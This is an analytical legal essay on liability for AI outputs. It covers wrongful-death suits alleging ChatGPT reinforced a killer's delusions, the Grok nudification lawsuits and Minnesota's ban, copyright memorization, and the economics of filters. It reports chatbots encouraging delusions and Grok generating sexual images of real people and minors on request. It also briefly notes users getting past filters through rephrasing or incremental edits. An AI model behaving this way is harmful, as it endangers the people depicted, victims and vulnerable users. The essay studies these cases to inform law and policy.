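The lawsuits over a killing by Stein-Erik Soelberg show how the defense changes depending on who sues. Soelberg killed his mother and then himself, allegedly after ChatGPT had reinforced his delusions. His estate is suing OpenAI in federal court, and his mother's estate is suing in state court. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that Judge Richard Seeborg refused to dismiss or pause the federal case in April 2026. He found "substantial doubt" that the state case would resolve the claims of Soelberg's estate, according to Law360's *Emily Lyons v. OpenAi Foundation et al* (2025). He did not decide who was responsible for the deaths.

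The estates of Soelberg and his mother will rely on many of the same conversations. OpenAI can argue that Soelberg wrote the prompts, accepted the terms and committed the crime, but it can't argue any of this about his mother. It would also struggle to claim that she misused ChatGPT, since she never used it. California has let bystanders sue over defective products since 1969.

The mother's estate faces a different difficulty, because a decision to kill someone else is a more obvious independent cause than a suicidal user's reliance on a chatbot. Courts also rarely require a company to control what other people do. California makes an exception for therapists whose patients threaten an identifiable victim, but OpenAI would deny being a therapist. The estate can answer that it is suing over what ChatGPT said to Soelberg as well as OpenAI's failure to stop him. The radio station was liable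 for encouraging reckless driving even though its listeners drove the cars.

Even if the mother's estate wins, the user's share of the fault could reduce what OpenAI owes. For noneconomic losses such as the loss of companionship, a California defendant pays only its own percentage of the fault. If a jury assigned 80 percent of the fault to Soelberg, who killed her, and 20 percent to OpenAI, OpenAI would owe 20 percent of those damages, and her estate would have to seek the rest from his.

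In *Joshi v. OpenAI*, the widow of a man killed in the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman's delusions and gave him information he used in planning. The output itself did not injure anyone, unlike a sexual image of a real person. The widow also argues that OpenAI negligently entrusted the gunman with ChatGPT, since it could have suspended his account. In September 2026, OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the case, saying it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The widow replied in October that the First Amendment does not protect the company.

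A provider will find it harder to deny knowledge once someone has complained about a particular user. In April 2026 a woman sued OpenAI over her ex-boyfriend, saying he would use ChatGPT to plan violence against her. The company said it had suspended his account the day it learned of the situation, but her lawyer accused it of refusing to act for months. A San Francisco judge ordered OpenAI to keep the account blocked and hand over the man's chat logs, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*. The logs may show whether the man had sent ChatGPT clear threats before anyone complained.

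## St. Clair v. xAI: users who ask for sexual images of real people

A fake sexual image of a real person is itself the injury, whereas ChatGPT's answers in the lawsuits over killings could hurt a victim only through something the user did afterwards. The user-prompt defense is strongest in sexual-image cases because the user usually wanted exactly the image that caused the harm. The best-known case is *St. Clair v. X.AI Holdings*, in federal court in New York, against Elon Musk's AI company xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok.

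### What users asked Grok to do

Users of the social network X could tag Grok under a photograph and ask for changes, and Grok posted the edited picture as a public reply. Users typed instructions such as "Remove her clothes", according to KQED's *Elon Musk's AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit*. Image generation became available to everyone on X in December 2025.

One study estimated that Grok then produced about 3 million sexualized images in 11 days, including 23,000 that appeared to show children, according to *Judge again denies X.AI's attempt to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026). Sexualized images made up about 65 percent of the pictures in the study. The estimate does not show how many of the people depicted had consented. Even so, xAI cannot say these outputs are rare, which is what OpenAI says about copied news articles.

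Ashley St. Clair, a conservative influencer and the mother of one of Musk's children, sued on January 15, 2026. She alleges that Grok depicted her as a child in a string bikini and as an adult in sexually explicit poses. She says that when she alerted xAI, Grok replied that it would not alter her images again without her consent, but that users could still obtain altered images of her (TheWrap's *Ashley St. Clair Sues Ex Elon Musk's xAI Over Grok-Generated Sexual Images*). The Hangzhou court held that a chatbot's promise did not bind its provider, so St. Clair's warning to xAI matters more than Grok's reply. If she can prove she gave that warning, it would show that xAI knew about the problem while it continued.

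St. Clair sued xAI, not the users who wrote the prompts. Barnes & Thornburg's *How Will Courts Address Potential Liability Against AI Companies?* (2026) lists nine claims against the company: defective design, defective manufacture, failure to warn, negligence, public nuisance, deceptive business practices, unjust enrichment, intentional infliction of emotional distress and violation of privacy rights. A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with a right the whole public shares. The nuisance claim concerns the service as a whole, so it depends less on who made each image.

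### How xAI and Musk have blamed users

Before St. Clair sued, Musk publicly argued that users were responsible for what they prompted Grok to make. In early January 2026 he wrote on X that anyone using Grok to make illegal content would suffer the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. On January 14 he added that Grok generates images only when users request them and refuses to produce anything illegal, although manipulated prompts might sometimes have unexpected results.

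The comparison with uploading fairly describes the user's guilt, but someone who uploads a nude picture already has it, while a user who types "Remove her clothes" has only a picture of someone dressed. Musk's second statement may even help St. Clair, because if xAI meant Grok to refuse such requests, the images are evidence that the product did not work as intended.

X also said that it had zero tolerance for nonconsensual nudity, and it limited image editing to paid accounts to improve accountability (Associated Press, 2026). Paying users are easier to identify, but identifying them does not stop them from making such images. Baldocchi notes in *Defective by Design?* that a free account in California could still produce them after X announced its restrictions.

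xAI has taken a similar position in a lawsuit against Minnesota, where it describes Grok's output as "images and videos that users create". It says that its rules forbid users to "nudify" real people and that it suspended 50,000 accounts in 2026. It has also sued one of its own users, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI's Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026).

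### The fight over the terms of service

On the day St. Clair sued, xAI moved her case from state to federal court and filed its own lawsuit against her in Texas. It claims that X's terms of service required her to sue there. OpenAI used its terms in *Raine* to argue that the user had misused ChatGPT, while xAI is using its terms to choose the court in which the victim can sue. St. Clair calls this "jurisdictional bullying", according to Law360's *X.AI LLC et al v. St Clair*. In August xAI asked the Texas court to let its suit continue (Law360's *X.AI Says Suit Against Mother Of Musk's Child Should Go On*).

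A class action in San José, *Doe v. X.AI*, is further along. Three of its four plaintiffs posted ordinary photographs on X in early January 2026 and say Grok published altered versions within days. xAI says they accepted the Texas clause by clicking "Got it" on a notice and continuing to use X. The fourth plaintiff is not alleged to be an X user. She says her father used Grok to make sexual images from pictures of her as a minor. He did not share them on X, so her claim depends on whether xAI can be liable for creating an image that Grok never published.

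On September 28, Judge P. Casey Pitts refused xAI's requests to move the case to Texas or pause it during related criminal proceedings, according to Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*. In a separate privacy case, another California judge found that Grok's sign-up screens did not give users reasonably conspicuous notice of the Texas clause (Law360's *XAI Can't Send Grok User's Privacy Suit To Texas, Judge Says*). Other judges have enforced X's clause, so the result may depend on which screens a user saw.

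| Case | Latest known step | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| *St. Clair v. X.AI* (New York) | Pending before Judge Andrew Carter | No known ruling on responsibility |
| *X.AI v. St. Clair* (Texas) | xAI opposed dismissal in August 2026 | No known ruling on the terms |
| *Doe v. X.AI* (California) | Judge refused a transfer or pause in September 2026 | The case continues in San José |
| *Doe 1 v. X.AI* (California) | Plaintiffs, who were depicted as children, expanded their complaint in July 2026 | No known ruling on responsibility |
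| *X.AI v. Ellison* (Minnesota) | Judge refused to suspend a state ban in September 2026 | The ban remains in force for now |

### Why the claim is about design

St. Clair's nine claims do not include defamation, although the *Doe* plaintiffs added it to theirs. A defamation claim would give xAI an argument like OpenAI's in *Walters*, because someone who sees the picture directly below the words "Remove her clothes" has good reason to think it is fake. But the picture can humiliate the person in it even if every viewer knows it is fake. A design claim does not depend on viewers believing the picture is real, and it does not ask a court to treat xAI as the publisher of someone else's message.

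In New York, a design is defective if it is not reasonably safe and its dangers outweigh its usefulness. xAI can argue that Grok is not intended for undressing strangers in images, since xAI's rules forbid it. But New York, like California, expects manufacturers to plan for foreseeable misuse. In 1990 the state's highest court allowed a claim against toy companies after one child threw part of a toy at another. St. Clair likewise alleges that xAI could have foreseen people using Grok to harass others (NBC News' *Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Elon Musk's children*).

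A more serious obstacle is a 1997 decision about a shooting on a Long Island commuter train. Victims sued the maker of the gunman's bullets, which expanded on impact to cause worse wounds. A federal appeals court, applying New York law, rejected the claim because the danger came from the bullets' function. xAI could argue that an image editor that follows instructions is also working as designed. But Grok can refuse to undress people and still be useful for other tasks, such as restoring old family photographs, whereas a bullet that cannot wound is useless. xAI's system also receives the photograph and the instruction before it generates anything, while a bullet maker cannot examine the target before each shot.

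If St. Clair wins, xAI may try to reduce what it owes by arguing that the users share the fault. New York generally lets a defendant who is no more than half to blame pay only its own share of noneconomic damages. But a court disregards another wrongdoer's share if the claimant could not bring that person into the case despite reasonable efforts. If the users are anonymous, xAI might have to pay their share too.

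### Whose content is the image?

Section 230 does not cover a company's own content, and the statute counts anyone who helps create or develop content, even "in part", as a provider of it. So xAI cannot claim Section 230's protection just by showing that the user also contributed. According to The Verge, St. Clair's complaint argues that material Grok generates and publishes is "xAI's own creation".

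A ruling about fraudulent advertisements supports St. Clair. In *Bouck v. Meta*, Meta argued that its advertising tools were neutral and that scammers had supplied all the offending content. In March 2026 a federal court refused to dismiss the case under Section 230 because the plaintiffs alleged that Meta's AI had generated some of the false text and images (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026). The court assumed these allegations were true, and the plaintiffs later lost, according to the Technology & Marketing Law Blog (2026).

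The court's reasoning fits Grok well. The user supplies a photograph of a clothed person and a short instruction that makes the intent clear, but the model generates the nudity that makes the result harmful. In the lyrics case, the Munich court never had to choose between the user's intent and the source of the content. xAI would have a better Section 230 argument if a user uploaded a nude picture and asked Grok only to sharpen it.

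If the images are xAI's own expression, it can try to invoke the First Amendment, but it can hardly claim that someone else provided them. If they are the users' expression, xAI has less speech of its own to defend. Minnesota has used xAI's phrase about "images and videos that users create" to argue this.

The state's position is also awkward because its brief argues that Grok only helps users create content, but elsewhere says that nudification is so automatic that a human's creative contribution is irrelevant. In New York, xAI could quote the first statement and St. Clair could quote the second.

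### Minnesota's ban on the tool

Minnesota's law took effect on August 1, 2026. It bans AI tools that let people make realistic images showing an identifiable person's intimate parts when the original picture did not show them. Companies face penalties of up to $500,000 per violation. The law exempts images that a human creator makes with substantial technical or artistic skill, such as careful work in Photoshop, so it treats writing a prompt very differently from making the picture by hand.

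xAI sued to block the law on July 27, arguing that it violates the First Amendment. Judge Donovan Frank refused an emergency order on July 31 and a preliminary injunction on September 4. Klasfeld (2026), in *Musk's company loses fight on 'nudification' ban*, quotes the judge's description of the state's view that "curtailing user violations after harmful images are circulated is not enough".

Judge Frank called the users' conduct "violations" but saw the ban on the tool as a direct response to a new kind of harm. He did not hold that xAI, rather than its users, creates the images. A legislature can therefore try to make the provider responsible without denying that the user did wrong. The judge has yet to decide whether the ban is constitutional, and his ruling rested partly on xAI's delay in suing. MPR News (2026) reported that xAI gave notice of an appeal.

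California's attorney general has sent xAI a cease-and-desist letter, and European regulators have opened investigations. In Europe, the Hamburg order about Campact could help people if Grok publicly posted altered pictures of them, because the court attributed a statement on Grok's account to xAI.

### The user's intent and the cost of refusing

Users choose whom to humiliate, which is a good reason to punish them. Federal lawmakers have focused on them. The TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 sets criminal penalties for individuals and requires platforms to have a procedure for removing the images. The DEFIANCE Act, which the Senate passed in January 2026, would let victims sue people who knowingly produce or distribute such images. But punishing users does not always help the victim. Minnesota cites testimony that more than half of victims do not know who targeted them.

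Two parties can be liable for the same injury, so the user's guilt does not make the provider innocent. A blunt request makes the user more blameworthy, but it also makes the harm easier for the provider to recognize, which gives xAI less of an excuse for carrying it out. In *Raine*, OpenAI's system had to detect danger from months of conversation. Recognizing the harm takes much less judgment when the prompt is a photograph of a clothed woman with the instruction "Remove her clothes."

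The defense is more convincing when the user hides the purpose, for example by getting past a working filter through a dozen small edits that each look harmless. That user's intent is just as bad, but the provider has less chance to recognize it. Under the Chinese guidance on provoked outputs, the provider would be liable only if it ignored a complaint, and St. Clair says she complained.

Refusing seems technically easy for xAI. According to Minnesota's brief, the company admits that it can selectively disable the editing feature. *Minnesota's AI 'Nudification' Law Already Changed Grok* (Ticong, 2026) reports that xAI had already changed Grok in the state before the September ruling. The greater drawback is that refusing would also block lawful images. xAI gives the examples of a consenting adult's picture and a satirical image of a politician as a shirtless strongman. Minnesota replies that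 the law exempts parody that nobody would take as real, and that consenting adults can take a nude photograph without AI. But the state also says the law covers a realistic picture that puts a fully clothed person in a Speedo. Some free-speech groups think parts of the law go too far.

These objections support a narrower law, but they are weak reasons to let software digitally undress a stranger on request. Software cannot tell from a photograph whether the person in it consents. Wrongly refusing a request inconveniences a consenting adult, while wrongly complying creates an image whose victim may never be able to remove every copy.

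A provider can refuse a prompt this easily only when it runs the model. The plaintiffs in *Doe 1* have also sued Stability AI, alleging that it trained downloadable models on child sexual abuse material and released them without adequate safeguards, so that other companies could build "nudify" apps on them (Lieff Cabraser). Stability does not receive the prompts entered into those apps and cannot refuse them, so the case against it depends on what it did before release, including whether it removed abuse images from the training data.

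## What each answer encourages companies to do

Rules about responsibility affect what companies do before anyone sues them. A provider has a much stronger financial reason to prevent harmful or infringing outputs if it expects to pay for them than if it expects its users to pay. Economists compare liability rules by asking what a company would do if it cared only about its own costs. Companies also care about their reputation, their regulators and the people they might harm, so this method is better at predicting whether a rule encourages more or less prevention than at predicting any one decision.

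### A filter that costs $2 million

Suppose a chatbot produces 10,000 infringing outputs a year and each one costs copyright owners $500, for a total of $5 million. An output filter would cost $2 million a year, stop 80 percent of these outputs, and prevent $4 million of harm.

A provider that is liable for every output pays $5 million without the filter. With the filter it pays $3 million, made up of $2 million for the filter and $1 million for the 2,000 outputs that still get through, so it buys the filter. A provider that can shift liability to its users pays nothing without the filter and $2 million with it, so it doesn't buy the filter.

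Most real providers are somewhere in between. If a provider expects to pay a share λ of the harm, it buys the filter when

λ × 0.8 × 10,000 × $500 > $2 million

which means when λ is more than one half. The share depends on enforcement as well as on the law, because a songwriter who never discovers a copy, or cannot afford to sue, collects nothing. A strict rule that owners rarely enforce can therefore have the same effect as a lenient one.

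In the United States, the way courts calculate statutory damages also gives providers more reason to stop a model from reproducing many works occasionally than one work often. An owner who chooses these damages normally gets one award per work, however many copies the infringer made. A provider whose model reproduced one song 10,000 times would owe at most $150,000 for it, but a provider whose model reproduced 10,000 different songs once each would normally owe at least $7.5 million.

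Now suppose the filter also blocks $3 million worth of lawful answers, such as parodies and short quotations. The provider bears $1 million of that loss because some customers cancel their subscriptions, and users bear the other $2 million. The provider's total cost with the filter rises to $4 million, which is still less than $5 million, so it buys the filter. But the filter now costs society $5 million and prevents only $4 million of harm. The provider buys it anyway because liability makes it count the copyright owners' losses but not the $2 million its users lose.

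### Four rules compared

The table shows what a provider that only wanted to minimize its costs would do under each rule.

| Rule | Training data and memorization | Filters | Warnings and terms of use | Records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider liable for every output | Reduces memorization wherever that costs less than paying damages | Blocks broadly, including doubtful cases | Requires users to reimburse it; warnings alone save little | Keeps what helps it find failures, but has reason to delete evidence of old ones |
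| Provider liable only for outputs of simple prompts | Removes what short, open requests can bring out | Concentrates on those requests | Forbids users to manipulate the system | Keeps full conversations, to prove that a user steered the model |
| Provider liable only if careless | Follows the industry's usual practice | Installs what a court would expect | Displays warnings and a complaint channel | Documents its tests and its responses to complaints |
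| User liable | Trains on whatever improves the product | Installs filters only if customers or regulators demand them | Makes users responsible for outputs | Keeps enough to identify the user |

Making the provider liable for every output encourages it to keep looking for better precautions. If a new filter cost $2.5 million and stopped 95 percent of infringing outputs, the provider's total cost would fall from $3 million to $2.75 million, and it would switch without a court telling it to. But the provider also pays even when someone spends hours extracting a text, so it may refuse whole subjects, as in the version of the example with lost parodies.

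A rule that holds the provider responsible only for outputs from simple prompts, which is close to the reasoning in the Munich song cases, weakens the provider's incentive. How much depends on how people use the product. In the example, the provider buys the $2 million filter only if more than 5,000 of the 10,000 outputs come from simple prompts. The rule also affects how a company tests its model. Vijayavallabh (2026), in *What Does a Copyright Budget Certify?*, found that Llama 3.1 70B reproduced none of 50 passages from a work it had memorized when the prompt contained 14 tokens of the original, but leaked 31 of them when the prompt contained 150. A company that tested only short prompts could truthfully report that it had found no copying, even though the model had memorized the text.

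Under a carelessness rule, a court would compare the filter's $2 million price with the $4 million of harm it prevents and find a provider without one at fault. The provider therefore buys the filter, and copyright owners bear the remaining $1 million of harm. The provider has no reason to pay for the better filter until courts expect one. However, a court can also count the $3 million of lawful answers lost to the filter. The filter then costs $5 million in total, more than the harm it prevents, so the court could decide that a careful company would not install it. A court applying strict liability has no reason to make this comparison, so a carelessness rule is better at preventing over-blocking, provided that judges can estimate these losses. Judges can check whether a website has a complaint button more easily than how thoroughly a developer cleaned its training data, so the rule favors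 visible precautions, like the notices and labels in the Chinese cases.

If users are liable, they have a reason to avoid obviously infringing requests. But they cannot inspect the training data, and a user who receives a copied verse in a supposedly new song may not recognize it. In theory, well-informed users would pay extra for a filtered chatbot, since the $2 million filter saves them $4 million in damages. Large businesses do negotiate over this risk, but a student using a free chatbot will probably never think about it.

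### Measures that change the model

Removing duplicates from training data is the best-established way to reduce memorization. *Merlin* (2026), a paper on deduplication software, summarizes a 2022 study in which deleting exact repeated passages cut verbatim memorization about tenfold. Duplicates are common. The study measured exact duplication rates of 6.7 percent in C4, a large collection of web text, and 18.6 percent in a collection of news. But slightly altered copies contribute about 0.8 times as much to memorization as exact ones do, so the software also has to find near-duplicates, such as lyrics that two websites punctuate differently. The main drawback is the computing needed to compare so much text, which *Rebalancing Token Importance in Language Models with TF-IDF Weighted Cross-Entropy Loss* (2026) describes as massive.

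Even deleting a text completely from the training data may not stop a model from reproducing it. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) reports that models could sometimes still complete sequences that the researchers had removed. A developer can delete everything that shares even a few consecutive words with a protected text, but this also removes a lot of unrelated material.

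Developers can also change the training procedure. *Apertus* (2025), the technical report on an openly released Swiss model, describes a method called Goldfish loss. During training, the software leaves about 2 percent of tokens out of the calculation that adjusts the model, so the model never learns to predict them at that point. The software chooses these tokens according to the 50 tokens before them, so it skips the same token every time a passage recurs. If a model later guessed each skipped token correctly 30 percent of the time, it would reproduce a 500-token passage with ten such tokens without error only about once in 170,000 tries. According to the report, the method suppressed verbatim copying in test models of up to 8 billion parameters without hurting their performance. However, a copy with a few wrong words could still infringe.

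The results are less favorable in fine-tuning, the extra training that adapts a finished model to a particular task. In *Early Detection and Reduction of Memorisation for Domain Adaptation and Instruction Tuning* (2025), the best method reduced memorization to 5.45 percent on average, with a 4.95 percent performance gap. Goldfish loss did nearly as well, with 6.05 percent memorization and a 5.18 percent gap.

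Unlearning is meant to make a trained model behave as if it had never seen a text. Lemley and Cooper consider it very difficult, and perhaps impossible, to remove the information entirely, and they warn that the attempt can damage the model's other abilities. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Certified Mitigation of Worst-Case LLM Copyright Infringement* that a model that unlearns a news article may also lose the facts in it, which copyright doesn't protect. *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* (2026) presents a newer approach, which is to suppress verbatim memorization by removing redundant attention heads, the components that relate words in a text to one another. The researchers worked with models of at most 6.9 billion parameters, so the method may not work on much larger commercial models.

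### Measures that change the answers

Prompt blocking takes the least computation of any safeguard, because software can refuse a request for "the lyrics of" a song before the model runs. But checking the prompt doesn't reveal what the model will write in response to an innocent request, and users can rephrase a blocked request, as the visitors to the Ultraman website in Guangzhou did. A provider can also use a standing instruction, called a system prompt, to tell the model not to copy.

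Zhang and colleagues compared such an instruction with several kinds of filter. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to reproduce two collections of news articles, then gave it the first 200 tokens of each article. Without any protection, about 20 percent of its answers contained a copied passage of more than 100 characters. The system prompt hardly helped in the worst cases. The longest match with the original article stayed at 542 characters in one collection and rose from 314 to 575 in the other.

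Their own filter, BloomScrub, compares each answer with a compact index of the protected texts. If it finds a long match, a second model rewrites the passage, and the filter checks the answer again. This reduced the share of answers with matches over 100 characters to 0.0 percent in one collection and 0.1 percent in the other, and the model answered factual questions about the articles almost as well as before. Matches over 50 characters still appeared in 10.9 and 5.6 percent of answers. The system could eliminate those by refusing to answer, but this lowered relevance from 2.9 to 2.6 and from 3.3 to 3.1 on a five-point scale. Some of these matches are harmless, such as the name "Fundamentalist Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints," which is over 50 characters long.

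The researchers deliberately trained the model to copy, so the 20 percent figure doesn't show how often commercial chatbots do so. The experiment is good evidence that an output filter can stop long verbatim quotations from works in its index, but it provides no evidence about close paraphrases or recognizable characters, which the filter was not designed to catch.

Stronger guarantees cost much more. Vijayavallabh studied a method in which a "safe" model, trained without the protected works, writes *n* drafts and the system picks one. The chance of producing any particular text is then at most *n* times the chance that the safe model would produce it in a single draft. In tests, the method never reproduced a protected passage almost word for word, even when the system picked drafts in a way meant to encourage copying. But generating the drafts cost 21.8 times as much as a rival method that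 offered no guarantee for any of the 758 passages tested. The largest suitable safe model also had only 7 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading commercial models have. A provider is unlikely to accept such a loss of quality under any of the four rules.

Licensing, unlike these measures, makes the copying lawful. In the example, a provider that is liable for every output would choose a license for all the works over the filter if the license cost less than $3 million, and users would lose no lawful answers. But it is difficult to find out which works need a license. Lemley and Cooper report that testing about 0.1 percent of the books in one collection took more than a year of computing time on graphics processors.

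### Liability for the model or for its outputs

A company's choice among these measures depends heavily on what the law treats as the infringing copy. Suppose the provider in the example could also spend $3 million a year on cleaning its data and retraining, which would cut both memorized works and infringing outputs by 90 percent.

| Measure | Provider's cost if outputs infringe | Provider's cost if the model infringes |
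|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $5 million | $5 million |
| Output filter | $3 million | $7 million |
| Data cleaning and retraining | $3.5 million | $3.5 million |

The right-hand column assumes that the provider owes $5 million for the works its model has memorized, whether or not any user ever sees them. The filter is then wasted money because the works stay in the model, so the provider retrains instead. If only outputs infringe, the filter is cheaper than retraining. The two prohibitions in the Munich lyrics case create pressure both to filter and to retrain.

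A rule about the model also protects copyright owners when a filter fails or someone bypasses it. Lemley and Cooper cite 2026 research in which additional training on some books led models to reproduce other copyrighted books. A filter in the provider's chatbot cannot stop that if people can download the model and train it themselves. But the rule makes a company pay for text that its filters may keep from readers. It could also lead a company to move its servers to another country instead of changing the model.

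Lemley and Cooper expect US courts to ask whether a work is easy to extract, a test that could reward both measures. They suggest a court might treat a memorized work as legally trivial if the finished product's safeguards make the work very hard to extract. They would prefer a rule based only on infringing outputs.

### The guardrail agreement in Concord v. Anthropic

*Concord v. Anthropic* shows that a lawsuit can lead to binding commitments about filters before any court decides who is responsible. Universal, Concord and other music publishers sued Anthropic in October 2023 because its chatbot, Claude, reproduced song lyrics. They asked for a preliminary injunction, the American form of interim order.

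Concord Music Group and Anthropic's *Stipulation and Proposed Order Regarding Preliminary Injunction Motion* (2025), which Judge Eumi Lee signed on January 2, settled part of the publishers' request for a preliminary injunction. Anthropic agreed to keep its existing safeguards and apply similar ones to the inputs and outputs of future models. It may change them as long as they do not become materially less effective. If the publishers report a failure, Anthropic must investigate and explain in writing when and how it will fix it, or state that it will not. The agreement does not restrict training on lyrics, and Anthropic admitted no fault. In March 2025, Judge Lee refused the rest of the requested injunction because money could compensate for any harm, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic seeks partial dismissal in music publishers' $3B lyrics suit*.

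The agreement describes Anthropic's guardrails as "already implemented", so it does not prove that liability led the company to add them. The publishers say Anthropic added them only after the lawsuit, while Anthropic says it had long used them and later strengthened them, according to PayAuthors' *Music publishers ask Judge Lee to rule that Anthropic infringed lyrics* (2026) and *Anthropic asks for summary judgment against the music publishers* (2026). The court's influence on the agreement is clearer, since Judge Lee had strongly recommended it at a hearing (ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Parties agree to stipulation* (2024)). The publishers also say the guardrails failed to stop Claude from reproducing lyrics from "White Christmas" and other songs after they sued (Music Business Worldwide's *Infringement on a massive scale* (2026)).

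A later ruling in the case gave providers a reason to monitor less. In October 2025 Judge Lee let the publishers' contributory infringement claim proceed because Anthropic's guardrails analyzed prompts and answers, and might therefore have alerted the company to specific infringements (Loeb & Loeb's *Concord Music Group, Inc. v. Anthropic PBC* (2025)). Without that monitoring, it would have been harder to accuse a company of knowing about them. This reason weakened after the *Cox* decision in March 2026, and the publishers dropped their secondary claims the next month. But monitoring records can still help a copyright owner prove willful infringement, which raises the maximum damages.

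The parties still dispute who made the copies. Anthropic argues that the person who enters the prompt is the direct infringer, and that the publishers' own agents prompted many of the outputs. The publishers answer in Concord Music Group's *Plaintiffs' Notice of Motion and Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2026) that Anthropic selected the training data, and that blaming users would punish people who asked for help with homework or a new song and got lyrics they had not requested. At a hearing on October 30, 2026, Judge Lee complained that she could not get clear answers about the categories of outputs at issue, according to Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'*.

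### Indemnities, codes, licenses and protections for minors

Some providers have volunteered to pay for their customers' infringements. In September 2023 Microsoft promised to defend business customers against copyright claims over the output of its AI products, provided they used the products' built-in filters. OpenAI made a similar promise that November. Its terms exclude customers who switched off or ignored its filters, or who should have known that an output infringed. Such an indemnity shifts the risk back to the provider by contract, even if the law places it on the user. In the filter example, a provider that had promised to cover more than half of the harm would buy the filter under any of the four rules. Making the indemnity conditional on filter use also gives customers a reason to leave the filters on. People who use free chatbots generally get no such promise.

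The copyright chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes closest to a carelessness rule. Signatories commit to appropriate and proportionate technical safeguards against outputs that unlawfully reproduce protected training material. They must also forbid infringing uses in their terms and accept complaints from copyright owners. For open-source models, a warning in the documentation can replace the ban in the terms. OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic signed the code, but Meta refused. The code appeared four months before the first Munich song ruling, so the ruling cannot have prompted it.

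Licenses in the music industry followed lawsuits more directly. Universal Music and Warner Music sued the music generators Udio and Suno in 2024. Universal settled with Udio in October 2025, and Warner settled with both in November. The companies announced licensed services at the same time, and Suno said it would replace its models. The settlements included the licenses, so the lawsuits very probably contributed to the licensing, but no court had held Udio or Suno liable. Both also wanted access to famous artists and recordings, which they could have sought without being sued.

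The threat of liability may also have led companies to add protections for minors, but the events came too close together to separate its effect from that of regulation and bad publicity. OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, about a month after Adam Raine's parents sued. Character.AI announced in October 2025 that it would stop users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots, a year after Megan Garcia sued and five months after a judge let most of her claims proceed. The US Federal Trade Commission had also opened an inquiry into both companies in September, and California passed a law on companion chatbots in October.

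xAI restricted Grok's image editing in Minnesota after the state banned "nudification" tools. Because the change was limited to one state, it is better evidence of the law's effect than a change made everywhere, which could come from a general improvement in the technology. But the Minnesota law was a statute with large penalties, so the example shows that legal pressure works, not that a court ruling attributing outputs to the company would have the same effect.

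Companies might hesitate to make repairs after a lawsuit if claimants could use the repairs as an admission of fault. US federal courts generally do not allow evidence of later repairs to prove fault or a defect, although they may allow it for other purposes, such as showing that a repair was feasible. The first Hangzhou court, by contrast, counted the platform's new filters against it.

### Objections to making providers pay

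The most general objection to filters is over-blocking, which means that they also stop lawful output. The example with lost lawful answers shows that this can make a filter do more harm than good. The objection is stronger for some kinds of output than for others. BloomScrub stopped long verbatim quotations with little loss of quality, but a filter for famous characters would also block parodies. Character.AI's restriction affected every teenager who used the app, including those who came to no harm. A court can reduce over-blocking by ordering a provider to block particular songs or statements instead of everything that resembles them.

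Small developers object that a filter costs them nearly as much as it costs a large company. If a small developer's chatbot produced 500 infringing outputs a year, the harm would be $250,000, and a $2 million filter would not be worth buying. Strict liability lets the developer pay the damages instead. An obligation to install the filter might put it out of business, or lead it to rent a model from a large company that already has a filter. Under a carelessness rule, a court can take the developer's size into account, but the developer still has to pay lawyers to find out what a judge considers reasonable.

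Developers of open-weight models have fewer ways to respond, because they cannot enforce a filter on someone else's computer. If a court treats the model itself as a copy, each download could also create a new infringing copy. Lemley and Cooper see no good policy reason to expose open models to more liability merely because of how developers distribute them. Copyright owners can reply that a downloaded copy is harder to correct. These developers can still clean their data and change their training before release, as the Apertus team did, so they could comply with a rule that judged them by those steps.

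The last objection is that users will take less care if the provider always pays. This is a serious concern when users extract material deliberately, because someone who spends an evening getting a novel out of a chatbot can easily stop. It matters little when someone asks for a superhero and receives Spider-Man, since reasonable care would not have prevented that. Holding deliberate users liable therefore makes sense, but releasing the provider completely in those cases would remove its reason to fix tricks it already knows about. If a thousand people copy the same trick from an online forum, the provider can stop them all with one change, while a copyright owner would have to find and sue each of them.
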